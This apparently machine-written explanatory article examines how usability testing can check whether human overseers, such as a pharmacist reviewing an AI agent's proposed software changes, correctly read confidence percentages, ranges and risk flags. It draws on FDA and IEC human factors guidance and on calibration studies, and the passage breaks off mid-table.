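# Testing whether human overseers correctly interpret AI confidence and uncertainty signals

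## Confidence signals, human overseers and usability testing

Many AI systems work under human supervision. For example, a radiologist reads a scan on which software has already marked suspicious areas, or an engineer approves code that an AI agent has written. These overseers review the system's outputs or proposed actions and can accept them, reject them or escalate them to somebody with more time or authority. They can rarely redo the work themselves, so the interface usually includes signals to help them decide where to look, such as a percentage, a range or a warning mark. These signals are useful only if overseers interpret them correctly, and whether they do is an empirical question. Makers of medical devices such as glucose meters and infusion pumps have faced similar questions for decades, and they answer them with usability testing, also called human factors testing.

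### The signals on the screen

A confidence signal is anything an AI interface shows about how likely an output is to be right. The simplest kind is a percentage next to the output. When the output is a number, the interface can show a range instead. For example, a system that predicts a blood potassium level of 4.1 might print "3.6 to 4.6" after it. The reader also needs to know the range's coverage, which is the share of cases in which the true value falls inside the range, to tell whether the range is cautious or bold.

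When the output is a category, a system can express uncertainty as a set of possible answers instead of a range. Software that classifies skin lesions may list both "melanoma" and "benign mole", and a longer list generally means the system is less certain. Language models also hedge in words ("this is probably the current dosage table"), and the reader has to judge how much confidence "probably" expresses. Some systems refuse to answer when their confidence falls below a threshold. The overseer then has to understand that any answer shown has cleared the threshold but may still be wrong.

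A risk flag, by contrast, marks an output or action that the system classifies as potentially harmful. The flag is either on or off, and the overseer normally cannot see how close an item came to the threshold.

### Calibration

A system is well calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right. If a system shows 100 outputs at 90% confidence, about 90 of them should be right; if only 70 are, it is overconfident at that level. Anyone with enough records can check this, and statisticians have several formulas for the size of a mismatch. Calibration describes a set of outputs, so one wrong answer at 90% does not show that the system is badly calibrated, since about ten in every hundred such answers should be wrong.

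A well-calibrated confidence signal can still be unhelpful. Suppose a system is right 900 times in 1,000 and prints "90%" beside every output. The signal is perfectly calibrated, but it doesn't help the overseer find the 100 mistakes.

Measuring a system's calibration also does not show whether overseers interpret its confidence signals correctly. An overseer may treat an accurate 90% as a guarantee, and usability testing is meant to catch this kind of misreading. Calibration measurements would catch a different problem, in which an overseer reads an overconfident 90% as the designers intended but goes wrong because the number is too high.

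### The change-review example

In a fictional hospital, an AI agent maintains the software that doctors use to enter prescriptions. The agent proposes 1,000 changes. One corrects the spelling of a drug name in a menu, another switches the default unit for a dose from milligrams to micrograms, and another raises the dose above which the software warns of an overdose. No change takes effect until the reviewer, a pharmacist who looks after the software, has dealt with it. The pharmacist knows a great deal about drugs, a fair amount about the software and little about statistics.

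The screen shows one change at a time, with the agent's short description, the altered lines and a confidence percentage for how likely the change is to work as described. Some changes also carry a risk flag. The pharmacist can accept the change, reject it or escalate it to a doctor and a software engineer. A change that raises the overdose threshold would warrant both 99% confidence and a risk flag if it were almost certain to work as described, because it may still endanger patients.

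Of the 1,000 changes, 20 are harmful. The system flags 65 changes, of which 16 are harmful and 49 are harmless, and leaves 4 harmful changes unflagged. The pharmacist does not know these totals unless the interface or the training supplies them. Over-reliance is accepting a change that should be rejected, and under-reliance is rejecting a sound one. Under-reliance can also cause harm, for instance when the rejected change would have corrected a faulty dose calculation.

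Suppose the switch from milligrams to micrograms is one of the four. It shows 96% and no flag, and the pharmacist accepts it. The next doctor who types "5" then orders a thousandth of the intended dose, and an inquiry would probably begin with the pharmacist.

### From user error to use error

The book chapter *Don't Blame the User* describes blaming the user as a natural reaction among people who watch usability tests, and says the temptation grows with an observer's emotional or financial stake in the device.

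In July 2000, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, issued guidance for manufacturers on the hazards of device use. *Medical Device Use-Safety* (Kaye and Crowley, 2000) noted that designers were good at analysing how components fail but considered few user actions beyond the most obvious ones. Yet research suggested that hazards from device use might far exceed those from device failure, in both frequency and consequence. Kaye and Crowley give the example of blood glucose meters. Diabetes often damages the retina, so many of the people who depended on these meters had trouble reading the small displays, however careful they were. Later models had larger displays, which reduced the hazard. An FDA leaflet drawn from the guidance, *Identifying and Understanding Medical Device Use Errors*, states that difficulties with devices are usually "a result of a poorly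 designed system".

Kaye and Crowley still used "user error" in one footnote, inside quotation marks. The term that replaced it, "use error", refers to something that happened during use and leaves its cause open. The FDA's *Applying Human Factors and Usability Engineering to Medical Devices* (2016) defines a use error as an action, or a failure to act, that differs from what the manufacturer expected and leads to a result that the user did not expect, that device failure alone does not explain, and that caused or could have caused harm.

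The word "alone" matters for AI oversight because, under the FDA's definition, an event caused by both device failure and human failure still counts as a use error and still calls for an examination of the interface. This applies when the pharmacist lets a harmful change through, since the system has already gone wrong by proposing it. A manufacturer might want to attribute the whole event to the device, or a hospital to the pharmacist, but neither would be consistent with the definition.

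The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), which publishes technical standards, defines use error more broadly in its standard for medical-device usability, IEC 62366-1. A South Korean study, *Usability vulnerabilities of elderly adults in at-home COVID-19 self-test kits*, paraphrases that definition as any action or inaction that departs from the intended use and has an unintended outcome, such as pushing a swab too far into the nose. The outcome need not be harmful. IEC's *Application of usability engineering to medical devices* (2020), an amendment to the standard, adds that use errors can often indicate flaws in the interface design. Investigators who apply the concept must examine the design first, though they may find that it was not at fault.

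Both definitions depend on a result, which suits a misread pump better than a misread percentage. A pharmacist who takes 96% for a guarantee will usually see no bad outcome, because most changes rated that high work. A colleague who understands the figure will sometimes accept a change that fails. Counting bad outcomes would therefore miss many misreadings and treat some correct readings as errors, so a test of confidence signals also has to find out what the person took the signal to mean.

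Manufacturers are not responsible for what the standards call abnormal use. The FDA's 2016 text limited the term to reckless or violative use and sabotage that no reasonable interface design could control. The IEC defines it as a conscious, deliberate act or omission that violates normal use and is also beyond any further reasonable control through the interface. Medtec China's *Why human factors terminology needs updating* argues that this leaves a gap. A relative who knowingly changes the settings on a patient's ventilator is not using it normally, but the use is not abnormal either, because a login screen would have stopped them. A manufacturer may be tempted to ignore such use.

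The same question will come up with overseers. After dozens of false alarms, the pharmacist might begin to accept flagged changes without reading them. This habit is deliberate and breaks the rules of the job, but it is also foreseeable, and a designer could reduce it, for example by cutting the number of false flags. The FDA's 2016 guidance lists among its sources of use-related hazards inappropriate user habits that the manufacturer anticipated and could have reduced but did not. On that reading, the test should cover the pharmacist's habit.

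### Where the rules stand

Manufacturers work from two sets of documents, one international and one American. IEC 62366-1 appeared in 2015 and replaced a 2007 standard. Its 2020 amendment addressed 22 inaccuracies that practitioners had reported, but did not fundamentally change the process. AAMI's *Application of usability engineering to medical devices* (2020) is the American edition, with the same text. The committee responsible for the standard promised to leave it unchanged until its stability date, which the IEC gives as 2026. After that, the committee can reconfirm, amend, replace or withdraw it.

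The FDA's guidance documents recommend a method, but a manufacturer may use another that satisfies the law. In April 2016, the FDA replaced Kaye and Crowley's guidance with a new version, which it did not revise for a decade. The agency then issued two documents within about ten weeks.

The first, on May 29, 2026, was the FDA's *Content of Human Factors Information in Medical Device Marketing Submissions* (2026), which followed drafts in 2016 and 2022. It covers how much of their human factors work manufacturers should include when they apply to market a device, and it applies to submissions from August 1. The second, on August 3, was a revision of the main guidance, the FDA's *Applying Human Factors and Usability Engineering to Medical Devices* (2026). Research Collective, a human factors consultancy, lists three changes: the FDA updated the definitions, shortened the section on documentation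 so that it points to the May guidance, and deleted the appendix containing an outline for the manufacturer's report. The method itself did not change. Emergo by UL's *FDA Updates Landmark Human Factors Guidance for Medical Devices* (2026) likewise reports that the revision harmonised terms but left the agency's expectations about critical tasks, safer design and final testing unchanged.

The new definitions draw more directly on the international standards. The definition of abnormal use now has essentially the IEC's wording, and "normal use", a term the Medtec China article wanted to abolish, now has an entry. The IEC's broader definition of use error, which does not require harm, is therefore the sensible basis for a test.

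The May guidance's three submission categories bear directly on confidence signals, because only the third calls for results from a final test with users. FDA staff went through examples at a July town hall, recorded in the FDA's *Content of Human Factors Information in Medical Device Marketing Submissions, Final Guidance* (2026). In one, a manufacturer improves the algorithm of software that detects gastrointestinal lesions but doesn't change the interface. This submission falls into the first category, which needs only a conclusion and a short summary.

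That is reasonable for a device whose screen means the same thing before and after the change, but less obviously so for one that displays confidence. A new algorithm may be right 80% of the time where the old one was right 90% of the time, and both may display "90%" identically. Users who had learned from experience how far to trust the figure would now trust it too much. The staff stressed that the categories determine only what a manufacturer submits, and that the standard of testing is the same for all three. A careful manufacturer could therefore still retest, but the category alone would not prompt it to.

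### Perceiving, interpreting, acting

The FDA's method centres on a simple model of use, adapted from a 1997 work by Redmill and Rajan. The user perceives information from the device, interprets it, makes a decision and acts on the controls. The device responds, and the cycle starts again. The guidance applies the model to a hand-held glucose meter by breaking its use into seven tasks. The first four concern the test strip, the finger, the drop of blood and the wait for a result. In the last three, the user reads the displayed value, interprets it and decides what to do next.

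The difference between reading a number and interpreting it determines what the hospital should repair when the pharmacist accepts a flagged change that goes wrong. The pharmacist may have missed the flag because it was a small grey icon below the edge of the window. Or the pharmacist may have seen it and taken it to mean "unusual" when it meant "potentially harmful". Or the pharmacist may have understood it and meant to escalate, but hit the accept button next to the flag. The software log would show an accepted change in all three cases. A larger icon would solve only the first problem.

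### From risk analysis to the final test

Long before recruiting test participants, the manufacturer does a use-related risk analysis, listing every user task, the errors that could occur in it and the harm they could cause. Tasks that could cause serious harm if a user does them wrongly or skips them are critical tasks, and the rest of the process concentrates on them. The FDA ranks tasks by the severity of the harm because the probability of a use error is very hard to determine. Kaye and Crowley also distrusted low probabilities because people often react worse to situations they seldom meet. In the change-review example, 98 of every 100 changes are harmless, so reviewers seldom meet a harmful one.

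Use errors often surprise the analysts who try to predict them, according to the 2016 guidance, so the next stage is to test the design with people. This formative evaluation takes place during development, to find weaknesses and change the interface. It can be as informal as showing people a paper mock-up of the review screen. Even the manufacturer's own employees may take part, although the FDA warns that their results can mislead if they know the product or hesitate to criticise it. The team revises the design and tests it again until it has no more changes to make.

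The summative test, which the FDA calls human factors validation testing, comes after the formative stage. It uses the finished interface and participants who represent the real users to show whether those users can carry out the critical tasks safely. If a manufacturer skips the formative stage and the final test uncovers design flaws, the FDA regards that test as a formative evaluation.

The IEC standard requires manufacturers to determine the root cause of any error or difficulty that could lead to a hazardous situation, including close calls, in which a participant almost makes an error but recovers in time. Manufacturers should draw on participants' comments as well as what observers saw. The standard also requires the test plan to define correct use for each hazardous scenario. This is fairly easy for a glucose meter but harder for a pharmacist looking at "96%", because the right response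 depends on what the change could damage and how often the system is right when it shows that figure.

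## What counts as reading a signal correctly

Before the first participant arrives, the team running a usability test has to write down what a person must say or do to count as having read a signal correctly. A team that sets this success criterion later will find something correct in almost everybody's answers. For *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) interviewed eight chatbot users about confidence displays, and several of them moved between conflicting meanings of "confidence" within a single hour-long interview. An analyst who chose the criterion afterwards could pass each of these users by selecting a remark that met it.

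### From noticing to acting

To read a signal correctly, an overseer must notice it, know what event it refers to, judge how far to believe it, and act accordingly. These four steps follow the FDA's cycle of perceiving, interpreting and acting, but they split interpretation in two because mistakes about what a signal means and how far to believe it need different corrections. One pharmacist may know what a percentage refers to and still take 96% for a guarantee, while another weighs the 96% sensibly but is mistaken about what it measures. The steps also resemble the "receive, understand, interpret, and apply" of the FDA's draft guidance *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025).

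What each step requires depends on the kind of signal. Statisticians call a list of possible answers a prediction set.

| Signal | Notice | Know the event | Judge how far to believe it | Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Percentage: "96%" beside a change | Sees the figure and which change it belongs to | The change works as described | About 4 in 100 such changes will not | Weighs the 4% against the harm a failure would do |
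| Range: potassium "4.1 (3.6 to 4.6)", 90% coverage | Sees both ends as well as the 4.1 | The true value lies inside the range | About 1 range in 10 misses the true value | Checks whether any value in the range would change the treatment |
| Prediction set: "melanoma, benign mole", 95% coverage | Reads the whole list | The true diagnosis is on the list | About 1 list in 20 omits it | Rules out the most dangerous name |
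| Worded hedge: "this is probably the current dosage table" | Sees the hedge and which claim it qualifies | The table is current | As often right as the designers' definition of "probably" | Checks the table's date before relying on it |

Each step depends on the one before it, so the score sheet needs a "not reached" entry. If a participant never saw the percentage, researchers can't tell whether they would have understood it.

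A participant can read both ends of a range aloud and still form the wrong belief, for instance that the potassium level cannot be above 4.6. The right action depends on whether the range crosses a point where the decision would change. Many laboratories treat potassium below 3.5 as low, so every value from 3.6 to 4.6 leads to the same treatment. A range of 3.2 to 4.2 would cross that limit, so the right action would be to repeat the test.

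With a prediction set, coverage is an average over many lists. Suppose the skin software examines 1,000 lesions. It gives one name for 800 of them and is right 770 times. It gives two names for the other 200, and the true diagnosis is among them 180 times. The lists contain the truth 950 times in 1,000, which is the advertised 95%, yet the two-name lists miss it one time in ten. Under a fair criterion, "usually one of these, but it could be something else" would therefore count as a correct reading of a two-name list, but "fifty-fifty" would not, because the list doesn't show which name is more likely.

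A hedge such as "probably" has a correct reading only if the designers define it. If the interface explains that the system uses "probably" for statements that are right 70% to 90% of the time, a participant who says it means "about three in four" has read it correctly. Without such an explanation, the team can measure how much people's readings vary but cannot mark any of them wrong.

### What the number refers to

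Percentages are also ambiguous, though they look more precise than words. "90% confident" has no definite meaning until somebody says which cases it covers and what is supposed to happen in 90% of them.

Weather forecasts show how much people's interpretation of a probability can differ from its intended meaning. Gigerenzer, Hertwig and colleagues (2005), in *A 30% Chance of Rain Tomorrow*, surveyed 750 people in Amsterdam, Athens, Berlin, Milan and New York. They offered three meanings for the forecast: rain in 30% of the region, rain for 30% of the time, or rain on 30% of days like tomorrow, which is what forecasters mean. About two-thirds of the New Yorkers chose the forecasters' meaning, but only a fifth to a third of the respondents in each European city did. The Europeans most often chose "30% of the time", and they most often picked the forecasters' meaning as the worst answer.

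The difference matters because if 30% refers to days, it may not rain at all, but if it refers to time or region, it will certainly rain, and only where or for how long is uncertain.

Most respondents could correctly restate the probability as 3 in 10 or as odds of 7 to 3 against, but they did not know its reference class, the set of cases in which one counts how often the event happens. Gigerenzer and colleagues describe a psychiatrist who told patients that Prozac carried a 30% to 50% chance of a sexual problem. The psychiatrist meant that 30% to 50% of patients would have a problem, but many patients thought they would have one in 30% to 50% of their own sexual encounters.

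People can misread AI confidence in the same way. Some of the people Warren and colleagues interviewed took a percentage as the chance that the answer was right, while others took it as the share of the answer that was accurate or came from the cited source. The "share" reading resembles "rain for 30% of the time" because it treats a possible error as a certain one. A pharmacist who believed that a tenth of every "90%" change was wrong might search each change for its bad line, find a harmless typing error and stop looking.

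Developers also attach confidence to different events. In *Beyond Single-Turn Confidence* (2026), which covers AI agents in customer service, the event is complete success at the customer's task, so a half-finished job or an action nobody requested counts as failure. One of its prompts has a model guess whether the agent succeeded and give the probability that the guess is correct. "No, 0.9" then means a 10% chance of success, and a screen that showed only the 0.9 would reverse the meaning. *Confidence Comes from Experience* (2026) illustrates a different confusion with an agent that orders groceries and puts the delivery in its owner's calendar. The agent reported 0.90 confidence because every command had returned a success code, but the codes were evidence that the commands had run, not that the owner would get the groceries on the right day. The agent had left out the delivery slot, so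 the date defaulted to today and the task failed.

Some confidence scores do not give the probability of any event. *SpatialBench-UC* (2026) describes software that checks whether AI-generated images follow spatial instructions. Its confidence score combines four measurements, including how strongly the software detects the objects and whether two detectors agree, and its developers call the score "interpretable rather than probabilistic". A score of 0.9 therefore does not mean that a verdict has a 90% chance of being right. The score can still help to rank images, so testers could ask overseers which of two verdicts is safer, but not what percentage of verdicts are right.

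In the hospital, the percentage refers to whether a change works as described, not whether it is harmful. The switch from milligrams to micrograms, shown at 96%, worked as described but was dangerous. A spelling correction shown at 80% may well fail, but the only result would be a misspelt menu.

Gigerenzer and colleagues recommend that forecasters explain both what a percentage counts and what it does not. The review screen might similarly read: "Of changes shown at 96%, about 96 in 100 match their descriptions. This figure does not measure whether the change is safe."

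To test whether participants know which event the signal refers to, the team needs a question whose answer depends on which meaning they have in mind. Asking for a paraphrase often doesn't reveal this, since many people in the rain survey just repeated that there was "a 3 in 10 chance". It would be better to ask the pharmacist, "This change did what its description said, and a patient was harmed. Was it one of the 96 or one of the 4?" The correct answer is one of the 96.

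The team should settle the wording of the question along with the criterion, because wording can change the result. In a 1980 study of 79 residents of Eugene, Oregon, mostly students, only 3% chose the "time" meaning of a rain forecast and 3% the "area" meaning. Gigerenzer and colleagues suggest that their own results may differ because of the sample, or because the 1980 study's most popular options were longer and more elaborately worded.

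### How far to believe it

Once the event has a definition, the hospital can compare the percentage with its records. Write n(c) for the number of changes shown at confidence c, and k(c) for the number of those that worked as described. The calibration gap at that level is

gap(c) = k(c) ÷ n(c) − c

A negative gap means the system is overconfident. Suppose the agent showed 90% confidence in each of 200 changes, and 160 of them worked. The success rate is 160 ÷ 200 = 80%, so the gap is 80% − 90% = −10 percentage points. Eight successes in ten changes would be weak evidence of overconfidence, because a system with a true success rate of 90% will get eight or fewer out of ten right about a quarter of the time.

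Expected calibration error (ECE) condenses the gaps at all levels into one number. It is the average size of the gap, with each level weighted by its share of the N changes:

ECE = Σ (n(c) ÷ N) × |gap(c)|

Suppose the agent shows only three confidence figures across its 1,000 changes. Of the 500 changes marked 99%, 495 work. Of the 300 marked 96%, 288 work. Of the 200 marked 90%, 160 work. The gaps are 0, 0 and −10 points, so the ECE is 0.2 × 10 = 2 points. The ECE is small even though changes marked 90% fail 20% of the time, twice the rate implied by that figure. A test team therefore needs the gap at every level that participants will see.

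Even a gap of zero can mislead if the reference class is too broad. Suppose 180 of the 200 changes at 90% had worked, matching the stated confidence. If 150 of them were changes to menu text and 147 of those worked, then only 33 of the 50 changes to dose calculations did. The 90% would be correct for the whole class, but about a third of the dose changes would fail. The method in *Confidence Comes from Experience* addresses this by looking up how often the model was right on similar tasks when it stated similar confidence. If there are few similar cases, the estimate moves towards the model's general success rate at that confidence.

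The same formula can measure how well people judge an AI's accuracy. *Learning to Trust* (Li and Steyvers, 2026) computed ECE between the AI's actual accuracy and the accuracy participants perceived, estimated from how often they judged the AI to be correct. In a usability test, the moderator could ask directly, "Of 100 changes shown at 90%, how many would you expect to work?"

### Separating the reader's error from the system's

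The answer to that question can be wrong for two reasons. Call it b, and call the true success rate a. Then

b − a = (b − c) + (c − a)

The first bracket is the reader's departure from the displayed figure, and the second is the displayed figure's departure from the truth. A pharmacist who takes 90% at face value when only 80% of such changes work has a reading error of zero and a signal error of 10 points. A colleague who treats 90% as a guarantee adds 10 points of their own. Crossing the two gives four cells:

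| | Reading right: expects 90 of 100 to work | Reading wrong: expects all 100 to work |
|---|---|---|
| **Signal sound:** 90 of 100 work | Belief matches the facts; nothing to repair | Belief 10 points too high because of the reading; examine the display |
| **Signal unsound:** 80 of 100 work | Belief 10 points too high because of the signal; recalibrate the system | Belief 20 points too high, half from each source; recalibrate and examine the display |

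In the lower left cell, the pharmacist has approved a bad change, but the fault lies in the device alone. The approval is not a use error under the FDA's 2016 definition, because a manufacturer that prints "90%" expects people to believe it. This is the cell where a hospital is most likely to blame the wrong party, since the pharmacist may seem to have trusted the machine too much.

Signals can be off by much more than 10 points. *VIALS* (2026), a benchmark of how well AI models interpret visual material from the life sciences, had models rate their confidence in each answer on a five-point scale. The scale defined "high" as "likely correct; only limited uncertainty remains", but accuracy among the high-confidence answers was at most 30%. A scientist who relied on that definition would have interpreted the rating correctly and still accepted mostly wrong answers.

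The verdict changes if the interface also gives the true rate, for instance in a note that 80% of recent changes shown at 90% worked. The correct answer is then 80, and a participant who still says 90 has made a use error by missing or disregarding available information. The FDA counts labelling and training as parts of the user interface, so stating the true rate in the training course would also qualify, although the agency warns that training depends on memory, which may be inaccurate or incomplete. A manufacturer would gain little by leaving the wrong number on the screen and putting the right one in a footnote, since a use error still calls for an examination of the design, and the obvious fix is to display "80%".

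One kind of answer does not fit neatly into the table. Suppose the screen shows only "90%" and a participant says "about 80", which is correct. The participant may have misread an inaccurate signal and reached the right number by luck, or may know that the AI is overconfident. Participants in Li and Steyvers' experiment learned to correct for an overconfident AI when they received feedback after every judgement. The moderator therefore has to ask for the reason. An answer based on evidence, such as "One in five of last month's nineties failed", should pass. A participant who says "I always knock a bit off" has misread the signal, and would reject too many good changes once the signal was recalibrated.

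### When to escalate

To say whether an action is in keeping with a belief, the team needs a threshold, and the threshold depends on what each mistake costs. Suppose the hospital decides that approving a harmful change is 19 times as costly as escalating a harmless one. Set the cost of a needless escalation at 1, and assume that the doctor and the engineer catch every harmful change that reaches them. If p is the chance that a change is harmful, the expected cost is

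- 19 × p for approving it
- 1 × (1 − p) for escalating it

Escalation is the better choice when 1 − p is less than 19p, that is, when p is greater than 1 ÷ (1 + 19), or 5%. If the doctor and the engineer caught only 80% of the harmful changes, escalation would prevent less harm, and the threshold would rise to 1 ÷ (1 + 0.8 × 19), about 6.2%.

The hospital has to supply the ratio, which determines whether the pharmacist should accept or escalate changes by default. Of the 1,000 changes, 20 are harmful, so a change has a 2% chance of being harmful if the pharmacist knows nothing else about it. The pharmacist should therefore accept it unless something, such as a risk flag, raises that chance above the 5% threshold. If the ratio were 99 to 1, the threshold would be 1%, and the pharmacist would need to escalate every change by default.

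The confidence percentage supplies only part of p. A change can do harm by failing or by working, so

p = (chance it fails × chance of harm if it fails) + (chance it works × chance of harm if it works)

The switch to micrograms has a confidence of 96%. If a failure would endanger a patient half the time and a success one time in ten, p is 0.04 × 0.5 + 0.96 × 0.1, or 11.6%. The spelling correction has a confidence of 80%. If it has a 1% chance of causing harm when it fails and none when it works, p is 0.2%. The pharmacist should therefore escalate the switch to micrograms, even though it has the higher confidence. The pharmacist has to estimate the chances of harm from knowledge of drugs and doctors, because the confidence percentage does not include them.

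An unsound signal can lead a careful reader to approve a change they should escalate. For example, a pharmacist might review a change to a dosage table that is harmless if it works but would hurt somebody in one failure out of three. If the displayed confidence is 90%, the chance of harm appears to be 10% ÷ 3, or 3.3%, which is below the threshold for escalation, so approval is the correct response to the signal. But if such changes really succeed only 80% of the time, the chance of harm is 6.7%, and the pharmacist should have escalated but had no way of knowing.

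The threshold also determines how exact a reading has to be. For the dosage table, where a third of failures are harmful, the decision changes when the believed success rate falls below 85%, because a 15% failure rate means a 5% chance of harm. When every failure is harmful, the decision changes at 95%. If the test contains both types of case, anyone who takes "90%" to mean between 85 and 95 in 100 will decide correctly on both, so the criterion can accept any answer in that range.

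### Scoring the reading and the decision separately

One argument for scoring only what people do is that harm to patients comes from the changes people approve, not from their beliefs about percentages. The rain survey gives this some support. Gigerenzer and colleagues also asked at what probability of rain people would take an umbrella on an hour's errand. The average was 55.9% among those who chose "days", 53.5% for "time" and 50.6% for "region", so people who disagreed about what the forecast meant would act on it at similar probabilities. LeClerc's psychology dissertation, *Communicating Weather and Climate Uncertainty*, also cites research in which people without expertise used probabilities in forecasts effectively.

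These results are a good reason not to demand textbook definitions from participants, but a weaker reason to ignore how they interpret the signal, because a wrong interpretation can lead to the right action in one case and the wrong action in the next. Suppose the pharmacist thinks "90%" means that nine lines in ten are correct. Given a ten-line change to a dose calculation, the pharmacist concludes that one line must be wrong and correctly escalates. Given a one-line change at 90%, the pharmacist reasons that a single line can hardly be nine-tenths correct and accepts it. If any failure of that line would be harmful, the chance of harm is 10%, twice the threshold, so the pharmacist should have escalated. A test that used only long changes would not detect this misinterpretation.

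An overseer can also read a signal correctly and still get a bad result. Imagine 100 changes, each with a 4% chance of being harmful. Approving them all lets through about four harmful changes, which are as bad as 4 × 19 = 76 needless escalations. Escalating them all causes about 96 needless escalations, so approval is the better policy. The team should therefore judge each decision by the threshold and the information available at the time, regardless of the outcome.

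Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (*Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration*, 2026) collected this kind of separate evidence. Their 210 participants watched recorded exchanges in which a person told an AI which puzzle piece to place. Participants rated how likely it was that the AI had chosen the right piece, judged how confident it seemed, and said how they would respond. With all three answers, a researcher can tell a participant who overlooked the AI's hedging from one who recognised it and accepted the move anyway.

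For the pharmacist, the score sheet should also separate mistaken beliefs from mistaken actions. If a participant takes 90% for a guarantee and therefore accepts the change to the dose calculation, the team should record the decision as wrong but mark only the belief step as failed. Marking the action step as failed too would count one mistake twice and might lead the designers to move the accept button needlessly. A participant who puts the chance of harm at 12% but accepts the change because the queue is long has read the signal correctly and failed only at the action step.

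## How people misread confidence and uncertainty displays

A team writing test scenarios can expect some people to mistake what a display refers to, others to give it too much or too little weight, and others to understand it but still make a poor decision. In several experiments, people read the display correctly but went wrong because the figure itself was misleading.

### Reading the wrong part of the display

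Rollwagen, Schiller and colleagues (2026), in *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling*, had sixteen hospital staff try software that forecasts how much care a ward's patients will need and how many staff will be absent. Twelve were ward managers or their assistants, who plan shifts regularly, and four were nurses. A dark line showed the forecast, and a lighter band around it showed the 95% prediction interval, which was wider on days when the forecast was less certain.

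Participants had to name the days in a short period of March on which, for instance, care demand was lowest or the forecast was least certain. The researchers scored the answers with F1, which combines precision (the share of named days that were right) and recall (the share of right days that the person named):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Suppose two days are correct and a participant names three days, one of which is correct. The participant's precision is then 1/3, recall is 1/2 and F1 is 0.4.

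| Question | Line only | Line and band | Line, band and record of past forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Days that needed action | 0.96 | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| Lowest care demand | 0.72 | 0.70 | 0.79 |
| Highest staff absence | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.68 |
| Least uncertain care forecast | – | 0.38 | 0.28 |
| Most uncertain absence forecast | – | 0.31 | 0.50 |

Many participants looked for the highest or lowest point of the band when they should have compared its width. One chose a day "because the forecast uncertainty indicates a peak there". Some confused the band with the forecast itself. An information button opened a note explaining that a wider band meant a less certain forecast, but people who had read it still made these mistakes.

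The low averages probably reflect a few people who understood the band and many who didn't, rather than partial understanding by everyone. For the least uncertain care forecast, the version with past forecasts had a mean score of 0.28 and a standard deviation of 0.45, which would fit four or five people answering perfectly and nearly all the others naming only wrong days. A test team would learn more from counting the people who understood a display than from averaging everyone's scores.

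The study was small, and the researchers drew the bands by hand to suit the questions. Participants always saw the version with past forecasts last, so practice may explain the rise from 0.31 to 0.50 on the final question. These limitations don't explain the large difference between the questions about the forecast and those about its uncertainty, since the same people answered both.

Participants almost always found the days that needed action. The interface marked those days in an overview, so participants could find them without understanding the uncertainty band, and would have passed a test that scored only this decision. When the band appeared, their average confidence in their decisions fell from 5.0 to 3.9 on a seven-point scale, although confidence was not reliably related to how well they had done. One participant asked, "what do I do with the uncertainty?" Another suggested planning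 spare staff on days when the absence forecast was uncertain.

Rollwagen and colleagues acknowledge that earlier researchers found users could understand prediction intervals without explanation. The task may account for some of the difference. The hospital staff had to compare interval widths along a line that rose and fell, and its peaks could distract them. A single range such as "3.6 to 4.6" has no peaks. A manufacturer that tests only a single range therefore doesn't learn whether users can read the chart it ships.

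People with statistical training also misread displays of uncertainty. *Researchers Misunderstand Confidence Intervals and Standard Error Bars* (Belia, Fidler and colleagues, 2005) reports a study of 473 published researchers in psychology, behavioural neuroscience and medicine who responded to an invitation to take part online. They adjusted a figure until two averages, each with an error bar, looked just far enough apart for the difference to be statistically significant. Many had severe misconceptions about how the bars relate to significance, and they did not adequately distinguish 95% confidence intervals from standard error bars. The two kinds of bar look identical, but in large samples a 95% confidence interval is about twice as long as a standard error bar. A range on a review screen is similarly ambiguous if the interface doesn't state its coverage, such as 95%.

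### Confidence that the system never expressed

People judge an AI's accuracy even when the screen shows no confidence information, and they tend to overestimate it. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2025), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, showed people a language model's answers to multiple-choice and short-answer questions, along with its explanations. They compared people's confidence in the answers with the model's internal confidence, and also compared how well people and the model could tell correct answers from incorrect ones.

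People overestimated the model's accuracy when they read its ordinary explanations. Longer explanations made them more confident even when the answers were no more accurate. Rewording the explanations to reflect the model's internal confidence brought people's estimates closer to the model's and made people better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

In the change-review example, a long and fluent description might therefore persuade the pharmacist that a change is sound, whatever percentage appears beside it. A test team can check this by showing two groups the same change with the same percentage, giving one group a short description and the other a long one.

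Participants in Poelitz and colleagues' puzzle experiment also overestimated the AI's accuracy. The AI had picked the right piece in only 36% of the recorded moves they judged. Participants who saw only its usual message, which was often vague and sometimes just repeated the instruction, rated the chance that it was right at 78 out of 100 on average and its apparent confidence at 86. The AI had expressed no doubt, and they seem to have interpreted that as confidence.

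When the researchers added a precise description of the chosen piece, the average rating of correctness fell to 67 but apparent confidence stayed at 86. Participants could evidently doubt the AI even when they thought it sounded sure, so an answer to "How sure is the system?" cannot substitute for an answer to "How likely is it to be right?"

Doctors, too, may treat an unqualified answer as a confident one. In *Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Rezaeian, Bayrak and Asan, 2025), 28 US clinicians, most of them radiologists, classified breast ultrasound images as healthy, benign or malignant. They first saw only the AI's diagnosis, and later also saw a percentage for each category. Percentages below 90% lowered their trust by 0.16 points and their agreement by 0.19 points on a five-point scale, compared with the diagnosis alone. Percentages of 90% or more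 raised each by about 0.1, which was too little to distinguish from chance. One would expect this pattern if the clinicians had assumed high confidence from the start and so learned something new only from a low percentage.

Every participant went through the conditions in the same order, so the effect of the confidence percentages cannot be separated from the effects of practice and fatigue. The images on which the AI was less confident may also have looked harder to the clinicians, who would then have agreed with it less readily even without a percentage. Rezaeian and colleagues write in their abstract that high confidence substantially increased trust, but their estimates do not support that.

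### Learning from feedback

An overseer who uses a system for months may discover that its confidence percentages are too high and start to discount them. To test how well people do this, Li and Steyvers had 200 online participants predict whether an AI was right, using little except its stated confidence. On each of 50 trials, participants watched coloured dots for one second, saw which colour the AI thought was more numerous and how confident it was, and judged whether it was correct. They immediately learned whether their judgment was right, and earned a cent if it was. The colours had equal numbers of dots, so watching more carefully could not help.

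Each participant saw one of four conditions, and the AI was right half the time in all of them. In the standard condition, the AI was more likely to be right than wrong when it displayed confidence above 50%. That threshold was 75% for the overconfident AI and 25% for the underconfident one. The fourth condition reversed the relationship, so low confidence meant the AI was probably right.

| Condition | Correct judgements, trials 1–10 | Correct judgements, trials 41–50 |
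|---|---|---|
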